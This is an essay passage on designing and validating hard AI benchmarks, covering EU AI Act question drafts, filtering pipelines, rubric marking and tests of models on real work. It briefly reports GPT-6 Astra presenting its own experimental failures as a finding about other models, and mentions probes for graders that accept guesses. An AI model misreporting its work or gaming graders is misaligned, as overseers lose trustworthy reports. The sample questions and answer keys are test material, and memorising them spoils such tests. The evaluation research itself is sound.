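Asking whether the model "poses systemic risk" would also be a mistake. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose model is over the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate a model under the threshold as one that does.

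Draft 3: Another firm trains the same dense model on a further 4 trillion tokens. Does it pass the Commission's one-third test for becoming a provider itself?

In the Act, a provider is the company legally responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here the extra training takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the answer is no.

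Remembering the 10²⁵ threshold is no longer enough, and a solver who takes a third of that number gets the wrong answer. But guessing still works half the time, and a solver can still ignore the formula and everything in Draft 2. Both calculations use the same 400 billion parameters, which cancel out, so the solver only has to notice that 4 trillion is less than a third of 15 trillion.

The next paragraph of the guidelines causes a worse problem, because it makes both answers to draft 3 defensible. If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The firm has exceeded even the higher limit, 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the answer would be yes, but draft 3 doesn't say what the firm knows. The writer could add that the firm knows the original compute, but a question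 about the exception would be better because the exception is more obscure than the main rule.

Draft 4: A dense general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has 400 billion parameters. A firm plans to continue training all of them, but doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original training took. Count six operations per parameter per token. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as they applied on 27 July 2026, how many tokens can the firm train on before it exceeds the indicative limit for becoming a provider?

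The answer is

(10²⁵ / 3) / (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.39 × 10¹²,

or about 1.39 trillion tokens. A blind guess won't produce that number, and the parameters no longer cancel. The likely wrong answers also tell the writer something. A model that answers 4.17 trillion has forgotten to divide by three, and one that answers 13.9 billion has used the limit for models without systemic risk.

Still, a leading model with search may well solve Draft 4. The rule is in a single public document that the question names, and the arithmetic takes one line. Removing the name would make the document harder to find but would bring back the ambiguity about which rule applies.

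### Checking that the rules still hold

The question includes the wording "as they applied on 27 July 2026" because the answer could change. The Commission's consolidated text of that date still has the 10²⁵ threshold, but it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The exception in Draft 4 uses whatever threshold is in the Act, so a new threshold would change the answer even if the guidelines stayed the same.

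The word "indicative" also matters, because the one-third limit is a rule of thumb, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*. The actual test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A lawyer could therefore reasonably refuse to answer "Does the firm become a provider?", but could answer Draft 4.

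### The tests in order of cost

A draft that fails a cheap test doesn't need an expensive one, so the order of the tests affects the total cost. Suppose a plain search costs $1 of the writer's time per draft and rejects half of all drafts, while an expert's check costs $25 per draft and rejects a fifth. Testing 100 drafts costs $1,350 if the search comes first ($100 plus 50 × $25) and $2,580 if the expert's check comes first ($2,500 plus 80 × $1). If the tests reject drafts independently of each other, the cheapest approach is to divide each test's cost by the share of drafts it rejects and start with the test that has the lowest result.

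For most questions that gives roughly the order below.

| Test | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | The answer is on the first page | Ask for something that follows from the fact |
| | Pages disagree | Add a date or a definition |
| | No answer | Go on |
| Closed-book model | Right every time | Use a less familiar rule or fact |
| | Right about as often as guessing | Ask for a number or a name instead |
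| | Wrong | Go on |
| Search-enabled model, several runs | Right every time | Read its working and close the route it took |
| | Right in some runs | Keep the difficulty as it is |
| | The same wrong answer every time | Check the key and the wording |
| | Different wrong answers | Go on to people |
| Outsider with the web | Right | Don't present the question as a test of expertise |
| | Wrong | Find out whether an expert gets it right |
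| Expert | Agrees with the key | Keep the key |
| | Gives another answer with sound reasons | Correct the key or state the missing assumption |
| | Can't answer | Try someone who has done that exact task, or drop the question |
| Removal of a source | Still answerable | Replace that source or stop calling the question synthesis |
| | No longer answerable | Keep the source |

A single run of a search-enabled model is weak evidence of how often it can answer a question. Even if the model fails all eight of its attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 31%, since a model with that rate fails eight independent attempts about 5% of the time. With twenty failures out of twenty, the upper limit is 14% at the same 5% threshold.

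When every run fails, the writer should recheck the reference answer. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) found that only a small fraction of questions have flawed reference answers, but these flaws have a very large effect on measured difficulty for models.

Draft 4 would probably pass the plain search, because the results page might list the guidelines but wouldn't show the number of tokens. A closed-book model may know the one-third rule but is less likely to remember the exception. Someone who is neither a lawyer nor an engineer could work out the answer from the guidelines in perhaps an hour, so Draft 4 doesn't test expertise. It tests whether a model reads past the main rule to the exception, which is useful for comparing small models that have search access.

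A question is worth checking with an expert even if answering it doesn't require one. The writer of Draft 3 had no reason to think the firm's knowledge mattered, but a specialist in the AI Act would probably have asked about it straight away.

The document-removal test shows that Draft 4 isn't a synthesis question, since the guidelines alone contain every rule it needs, including the Act's threshold. Asking about the largest K2-Horizon model instead of an invented one would add a second document, because the solver couldn't answer without the token count and active parameters in the developers' report. Removing the legal text might make no difference, however, because many models remember the threshold.

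Removal comes last because each document needs its own round of attempts, and someone who has already seen all the documents can't take part. When models do the work, removal takes so little effort that it can come much earlier. *K2-Horizon* describes an automatic version for questions about sets of long documents. A model tries to answer from each required document alone, and a single answer that matches the key is enough to reject the question. Another model then checks the remaining questions for correctness and ambiguity, or, in rushed runs, the developers rely on agreement between the model that wrote the question and the one that answered it. About 48,000 examples passed the whole process and 145,000, or roughly three out of four, failed.

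### Asking a model for hard questions

When the K2-Horizon developers were making science questions to train their models, they tried simply asking a model to write hard ones. This had little effect in early tests, though they give no figures. The result isn't surprising, because a model has little basis for judging which of its questions are hard without results from anyone attempting them.

Giving the question-writing model feedback worked better. This model wrote a batch of questions from passages in a few related documents, and a smaller model tried to answer them without the passages. The developers then told the first model which questions the smaller one had solved and asked for a harder batch. They also had the first model consider whether an expert could answer each question from general knowledge alone.

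The smaller model answered every question twice, once with the supporting passages and once without. This gives four possible results:

| Without the passages | With the passages | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | General knowledge is enough |
| Wrong | Right | The question depends on the source |
| Wrong | Wrong | Too hard for this model, or faulty |
| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess, or misleading passages |

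The developers valued the questions in the second row most. Feedback that only asks for harder questions will push the writer towards the third row, where the faulty questions end up. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026), which trains models to reason about space, deals with this by sorting questions into easy, hard and "frontier". It tells the question-writing model to write fewer like the easy ones and fewer like the hard ones, because the hard ones may be ambiguous. That instruction seems better for a benchmark too, unless people will check all the hard questions.

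K2-Horizon's developers used another set of checks for problems based on proofs in machine-learning theory. A "cold solver" attempts the problem from its text alone and reports any missing assumption or ambiguous wording. A "shortcut probe" tries to get the marking program to accept a guess or a number copied from the question. A consistency check compares the answer key with the theorem in the original paper. On Draft 3, a good cold solver should have asked whether the firm knew the original compute, and a shortcut probe should have found that "no" is right half the time.

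### OpenSeeker's two filters

*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye et al., 2026) describes a way to produce search questions in bulk, also for training. A program picks a web page and follows its links to several others. The first page's main subject will be the answer, and a model lists the people, places and things on those pages that relate to it. The model writes a question that takes several of the links to solve, then replaces the names with vague descriptions so that nobody can search for them directly.

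A question has to pass two filters. A strong model must fail to answer it closed-book, and the same model must answer it correctly when given the evidence. The second filter reverses much of the increase in the error rate caused by the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a model filter left 190 sound questions and 50 with wrong keys, an error rate of 21%. Suppose a model that sees the evidence agrees with the key on 90% of the sound questions and 10% of those with wrong keys. That leaves 171 sound questions and 5 with wrong keys, an error rate of just under 3%.

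Passing both filters doesn't show that the answer is unique, because the model in the second filter is given only the pages about the intended answer. Neither filter tests a model with search, so a question could pass even if it can be answered with a single query. The second filter also discards any question the model can't reason through when given the evidence, so nearly all the remaining difficulty is in finding the pages. That suits a search benchmark, but the same filters would remove most of the best questions from a test of long analysis.

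Du and colleagues ran the same model on their set of about 1,400 Chinese questions and on BrowseComp-ZH. It averaged 46 tool calls per question on their set and 27 on BrowseComp-ZH. They take this as evidence that their questions are harder. It may be, but a model would also search for a long time if the description fitted several answers and it couldn't decide between them.

### Can a model answer its own question?

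Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, gave 16 models an answer and asked for a question with that as its only possible answer. The models then answered their own questions without seeing the original answer. GPT-4, for example, received 488 and wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When it answered that question, it correctly said 77.

The 3,443 answers were three-digit numbers, numbers attached to a fact (such as a year), well-known names and obscure names. With numbers, models were much worse at writing questions than at answering them. For some Command-R and Llama 3 models, the gap on three-digit numbers was over 80 percentage points. With names, models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons.

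The failed questions about three-digit numbers often had several steps, such as adding up the legs of a person, a cat and a spider. The successful ones mostly asked for a single operation or a plain fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. The models seem to have written questions too complicated for them to keep track of, so they may be unreliable at writing hard ones.

But the models could often correctly answer the invalid questions they had written. Claude Opus did so in 33% of cases. A simple check is to have the model answer each question without seeing the key, then review any mismatch. Deleting every mismatch would discard the hard questions a benchmark writer wants, because for obscure names the question was usually fine and the model couldn't answer it.

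Balepur and colleagues advise people to write the questions themselves and let the model supply the answers when the answers are numbers, and to do the reverse when the answers are names. Draft 4 follows the advice for numbers, since it started from a rule and the number came out of the calculation. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes in adding up primes. It is less clear whether it would do as well with a chain of legal conditions.

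### What ELAIPBench asked of human writers

For *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people write 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 AI research papers. The ten writers and the ten people who checked their work had all published in the field. Writers were told to choose papers they knew thoroughly, but not famous ones that models might have memorised. They were also told not to write questions that keyword matching could answer, or to use technical terms that weren't in the paper. Wrong options had to contain partial truths. For every option, the writer had to copy out the passages that supported their judgement of whether it was correct.

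These instructions are much more specific than "write a hard question", but they didn't work much better on their own. Three small models read the paper and tried each question, and if any of them got it right, the expert had to revise it. 67% of the first drafts failed this test. Like the question-writing model in K2-Horizon, the experts needed to see which of their questions a model could solve.

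A second person then tried to answer each question from the copied passages. This is OpenSeeker's second filter with a human in place of the model. The first time, 38% of the questions failed, which is a high rate for experts writing about papers they knew well. This suggests that without such a check, a question will often have an answer that only its writer can work out.

Finally, a third person answered from the whole paper, with a target of 20 minutes. The payments set this person against the writer:

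| Third person's result | Label | Questions | Writer's bonus | Third person's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right within 20 minutes | Easy | 85 | None | 30 yuan |
| Right, but late | Moderate | 109 | 30 yuan | None |
| Wrong | Hard | 209 | 60 yuan | None |

The project took six months and cost about 50,000 yuan, or roughly $17 per question, less than a tenth of GPQA's cost per question. The paper reports that human experts scored 48% within 20 minutes, but that figure includes the moderate questions, which they answered after the time limit. Within the limit, they got 85 of 403 questions right, or 21%.

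The bonuses reward a writer for any question that the third person gets wrong, whether it is deep or just misleading. The results on ELAIPBench's hard questions suggest that this is a problem. GPT-5 scored 86% on the easy questions, 74% on the moderate ones and 1% on the hard ones, and no model got more than 2 of the 209 hard questions right. Most of the benchmark's questions have two or three correct options. If there are four options in total, blind guessing would get at least 10% of the hard set right, or about 21 questions.

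Difficulty alone doesn't push scores that far below guessing. The model filter can't explain the low scores either, because the moderate questions went through the same filter. The hard questions differ from the others only in that one person disagreed with the key, and then nearly every model chose a different answer from the key too. Some wrong options may have been convincing enough to mislead everybody, but many of the keys may be wrong, or right only for someone who has read nothing but the passages the writer chose.

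A fourth person could have answered the 209 hard questions with no time limit and then compared their reasons with the writer's. At 30 yuan per question, this would have raised the cost by about an eighth.

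## When experts can no longer write questions that models fail

Asking another expert to settle a disputed answer key works only if some person can find the right answer. Such people are getting harder to find for short reasoning questions, because models now outscore specialists on GPQA and have solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4.

In May 2026 Epoch AI called the usual design for a reasoning benchmark obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to mark, that an expert can do in several hours each, and on which experts outperform models. A new benchmark has to drop at least one of these features, which makes it slower and more expensive to build.

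### Giving up one of four features

Adding pictures is probably the easiest option. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. The researchers had no proper human baseline, but their informal attempts suggested that a person could finish in well under half an hour.

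Pictures may not keep a test hard for long, though. Epoch AI said that ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games whose rules the player has to discover, arguably fits this category too. Within months, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Another option is longer tasks. Epoch AI suggested replacing tests like GraphWalks, which simply fill a model's input with text, with long runs of card-based games or software projects such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use. It has since tried Slay the Spire, a strategy game played with cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic setting. Testers can raise the difficulty of a game like this without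 writing anything new. At the hardest setting, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models' training data probably included years of advice about the game, so Epoch AI also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for top players.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad set a precedent for giving up easy grading. Its official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. This was unusual for a benchmark, but it went so smoothly that few people remarked on it. Epoch AI suggests using other professions' judges in the same way, to see whether a model can win a best-paper award, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. The results would be informative, but a single acceptance or rejection involves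 a lot of luck, and a journal won't consider 200 submissions from each model.

The remaining option is to stop requiring that experts do better than models. On some tasks, scores can keep rising after a model passes the human level. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well an AI system carries out the later stages of training another model. The score to beat is 51.1%, and Epoch AI sees no reason why scores couldn't go higher.

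"Obsolete" is slightly too strong for existing benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam mostly follows the old approach, and its best score of 61.4% leaves some room for improvement even after allowing for wrong answer keys. The argument is also about reasoning, and tests of memory and search, such as AA-Omniscience and LiveBrowseComp, still distinguish between good models even though they are text only and easy to mark.

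### When nobody can check the whole answer

Marro and colleagues expect a worse problem than a shortage of hard questions. In what they call the post-comprehension regime, benchmarks can no longer measure improvement in the best models, because at least one of these things is true:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- Nobody can verify a reference answer, even if a model supplies one.
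- Nobody can judge a whole answer.
- Difficulty labels mean nothing, because people can't tell a real challenge from a badly posed question.

Their evidence for the first premise is how quickly mathematics tests become too easy for models. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, as soon as the problems came out. These results show that questions don't stay hard for long, which isn't quite the same as people being unable to write hard ones. The many errors in FrontierMath's expert-written problems are better evidence for the other premises.

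Marro and colleagues propose a way to grade answers without an answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic can point to an error that a judge confirms within a fixed budget. The method relies on one alleged error being easier to check than a whole solution. A judge who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes the claim on page 12.

The test runs like this:

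1. A model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models may attack either. A single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question.
3. The author accepts that answer or claims that it contains a particular error, or a gap that makes it impossible to check.
4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and the models that aren't involved vote on it. If they disagree, a person decides.

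The results go into a formula like the one for item response theory, with every question's discrimination set to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

P is the chance that a model's answer survives, and β is that model's strength at answering. The question's difficulty is α + δ, where α is the author's strength at writing questions and δ is how much harder or easier this question is than the author's others. Each model therefore gets one score for answering and another for writing questions that are hard but answerable.

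Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 answers. Running the models cost about $3,300, and people spent about 90 hours on the disputed claims. The answering scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics contests. Scores computed from part of the data predicted the remaining outcomes 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome. The ranking hardly changed when a model, even GPT-3.5, replaced the people as final judge.

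This works well as a demonstration, but it hasn't shown that the method can serve its purpose. The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so almost any mathematics test would have put them in roughly the right order. The four best clustered at the top, and people want a new benchmark to tell such models apart. The questions were also not too hard for judges with degrees in mathematics or computer science.

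Critics can miss errors too. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. That happened in 4.2% of pairs overall, but in at most 0.4% of pairs from two leading models. The lower rate is reassuring unless the leading models share a false assumption, because they would then give the same wrong answer and none would flag it.

### Questions that nobody has answered

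The answer to an unsolved problem can be easy to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses this difference between finding a solution and checking one. Epoch AI looks for problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but where a program can check a proposed solution. Such problems are hard to find, but once the program exists, it can mark any number of attempts.

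That partly answers the objection that short-answer exams can reach only the easier parts of an open problem. In the stable-matching problem described earlier, a writer who needs a fixed answer key can ask only for a construction that reaches the known lower bound on the maximum number of matchings, 2.28ⁿ. A checking program lets the writer ask for a market of any size n with more than 2.28ⁿ stable matchings. One such market would raise the lower bound, because the numbers of matchings multiply when several copies are combined and everyone prefers the people in their own copy. The program only has to count the matchings in one copy, which is feasible if the market isn't too large.

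This method can't lower the upper bound of 3.55ⁿ, because that takes a proof about every possible market, which no example can provide. The writer also has to decide how large an improvement counts, since 2.2801ⁿ would technically be a new record.

Proofs that a computer can check cover some of the rest. The program Lean, for instance, verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI hadn't released it. Lean checks the steps, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what physicists mean by the problem. Marro and colleagues argue that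 formal checking can't fully replace human judgement because it depends on a correct specification.

Models had solved other open problems by then. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it shared two further results on the gaps between prime numbers when it released the model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

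These results show that models can do original research, but they don't show which model is better at it, because laboratories choose which problems to attempt and needn't announce their failures. A benchmark uses a list of problems fixed in advance. Epoch AI concedes that even with a fixed list, open problems may not produce a simple accuracy score, and it values each one partly as a case study. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem also becomes a less reliable test, because later models may remember the answer.

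### Professional questions with a checklist

Most professional questions have neither an answer key nor a solution that a program can test. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. A typical question is about 200 words long and describes a specific European situation with at least one source of friction, such as a German personnel decision that involves the works council, which represents employees. It states a goal but none of the steps. The writer also supplies a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer must do.

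Each question then had to pass a difficulty filter. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered it, and a Google model graded the answer against the checklist. Writers revised the question, the checklist or both until the average score over five runs was 60% or lower, which took about 30 attempts per question.

Two experts marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. They went through the checklist, rated five general qualities such as reasoning and communication from 1 to 5, and ranked all the answers. A question counted as solved if the average rating was at least 3 and the answer met at least 60% of the checklist. Marking the six models' answers to one question took each expert about five hours, and all the marking took more than 4,000 hours. For 33 of the questions, the writers also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts marked blind along with the models' answers.

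| Answers from | Solved | Checklist met | Average rating | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.64 | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.41 | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 | 5.7% |

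Most of the experts' large lead over Claude Fable 5 comes from the checklist. The people who wrote the 33 ideal answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the markers would look for. On the general ratings, the experts led by only 0.19 points, though on a smaller set of questions. A fairer baseline would be an expert in the same field who had never seen the checklist.

The rankings are better evidence of a real gap, because the markers preferred the human answer to all six models' answers about three-quarters of the time. Even so, the filter may have made the checklists unfair to models. Someone who revises a checklist thirty times until a model fails can end up with points that only the person who lived through the case would think of. An automatic check rejected checklists that didn't match their questions, but it could still pass points that were relevant but unnecessary.

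### Errors in the rubric and in the marking

Replacing the answer key with a rubric and a judge introduces new errors, even when the judge is human. The two experts who ranked the same EuroExec answers often disagreed, and their rankings had a Kendall correlation (τ) of 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means they put a random pair of answers in the same order (1 + τ)/2 = 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the answers by checklist score raised agreement only to about 72%.

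Random disagreement mostly averages out. According to Arnal and colleagues, 100 questions would have been enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level. But averaging doesn't remove a fault in the checklist or a preference that all the markers share. Models tend to favour their own answers, for example, so the filter used one company's model to answer and another's to mark. The team relied on people for the final results and found that automatic measures fell short on questions like these.

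The choice of pass mark can matter more than the choice of marker. Suppose a rubric has 20 points and a model meets each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. It passes 99% of the tasks if the pass mark is 60%, but only 7% if the pass mark is 95%. Strict pass marks also magnify the effect of marking errors. If the marker has a 5% chance of misjudging each point, 26% of flawless answers will fail at the 95% mark.

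Different pass marks make headline scores from different rubrics almost impossible to compare. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes 50 professional tax assignments with a 95% pass mark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads by passing 10.8% of attempts, but its work could still be mostly good. In EuroExec, Claude Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist on average, just above the 60% pass mark, so a slightly stricter mark could have lowered its solve rate a lot. Testers should publish the average share of points met along with the pass rate.

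*ShellBench* (2026) describes a few newer benchmarks that avoid rubrics or limit what the judge decides. GDPval has experts choose between a model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. AutomationBench gives models 600 business workflows in simulated apps, plants misleading records, and checks the final state of the apps with fixed tests. MKA instead marks 200 tasks against 14,284 separate criteria, about 71 per task, so that one wrong judgment changes the score very little.

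### Whole pieces of work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to do most of the marking on much longer tasks. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, mostly by submitting projects they had already finished that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the team keeps about 90% of the tasks private.

The team rejected any task whose only proposed test was to ask a model whether the result looked right. "Design an RPG game with monsters" would break this rule. A task to reproduce an existing game is acceptable because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, characters and events. For videos and other results that need a model judge, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program calculates the score from the answers.

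The public tasks come in three tiers. The figures show how often a system got full marks, as of June 2026.

| Model and the software it worked through | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 33.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
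| Claude Opus 4.7, Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

On the hardest tier, 2.6% is one task out of 38, so counting only full marks can't rank the models. Partial credit separates them better, with GPT-5.5 in Codex averaging 11.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's own software averaging 0.9.

The two rows for GPT-5.4 show that scores on tests of this kind can depend on the software as well as the model, since GPT-5.4 did almost three times as well in OpenClaw as in Codex. Sun and colleagues find that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of software, but they limit this finding to well-engineered software.

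Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that a test of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, rather than spread tasks across the whole economy. That makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, but someone who wants to know which jobs AI can already do needs a test that covers the whole economy.

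Scores on real work started low but have been rising. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The highest pass rate was 2.5% when the index came out and rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning, with roughly the information a new employee would have. The models had one attempt and no help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric on average. It still counts every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted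 it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas the human designer had drawn a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch AI's general index of model ability. The test will tend to understate progress if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do. Epoch AI has already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and now partly automates that work.

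A failed project rarely shows what the model lacked. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attributed to missing professional knowledge. But the models also tended to write scripts where an expert would have used specialised graphical software, so some of those failures may reflect weak skills with that software. Epoch AI argues for keeping reasoning benchmarks for this reason. GPT-6 Astra's token mistake, for instance, could come from poor reasoning about experiments or from not looking at the failed runs. Giving the model the run logs and a short question about why 22% of the answers are missing would help to tell which.
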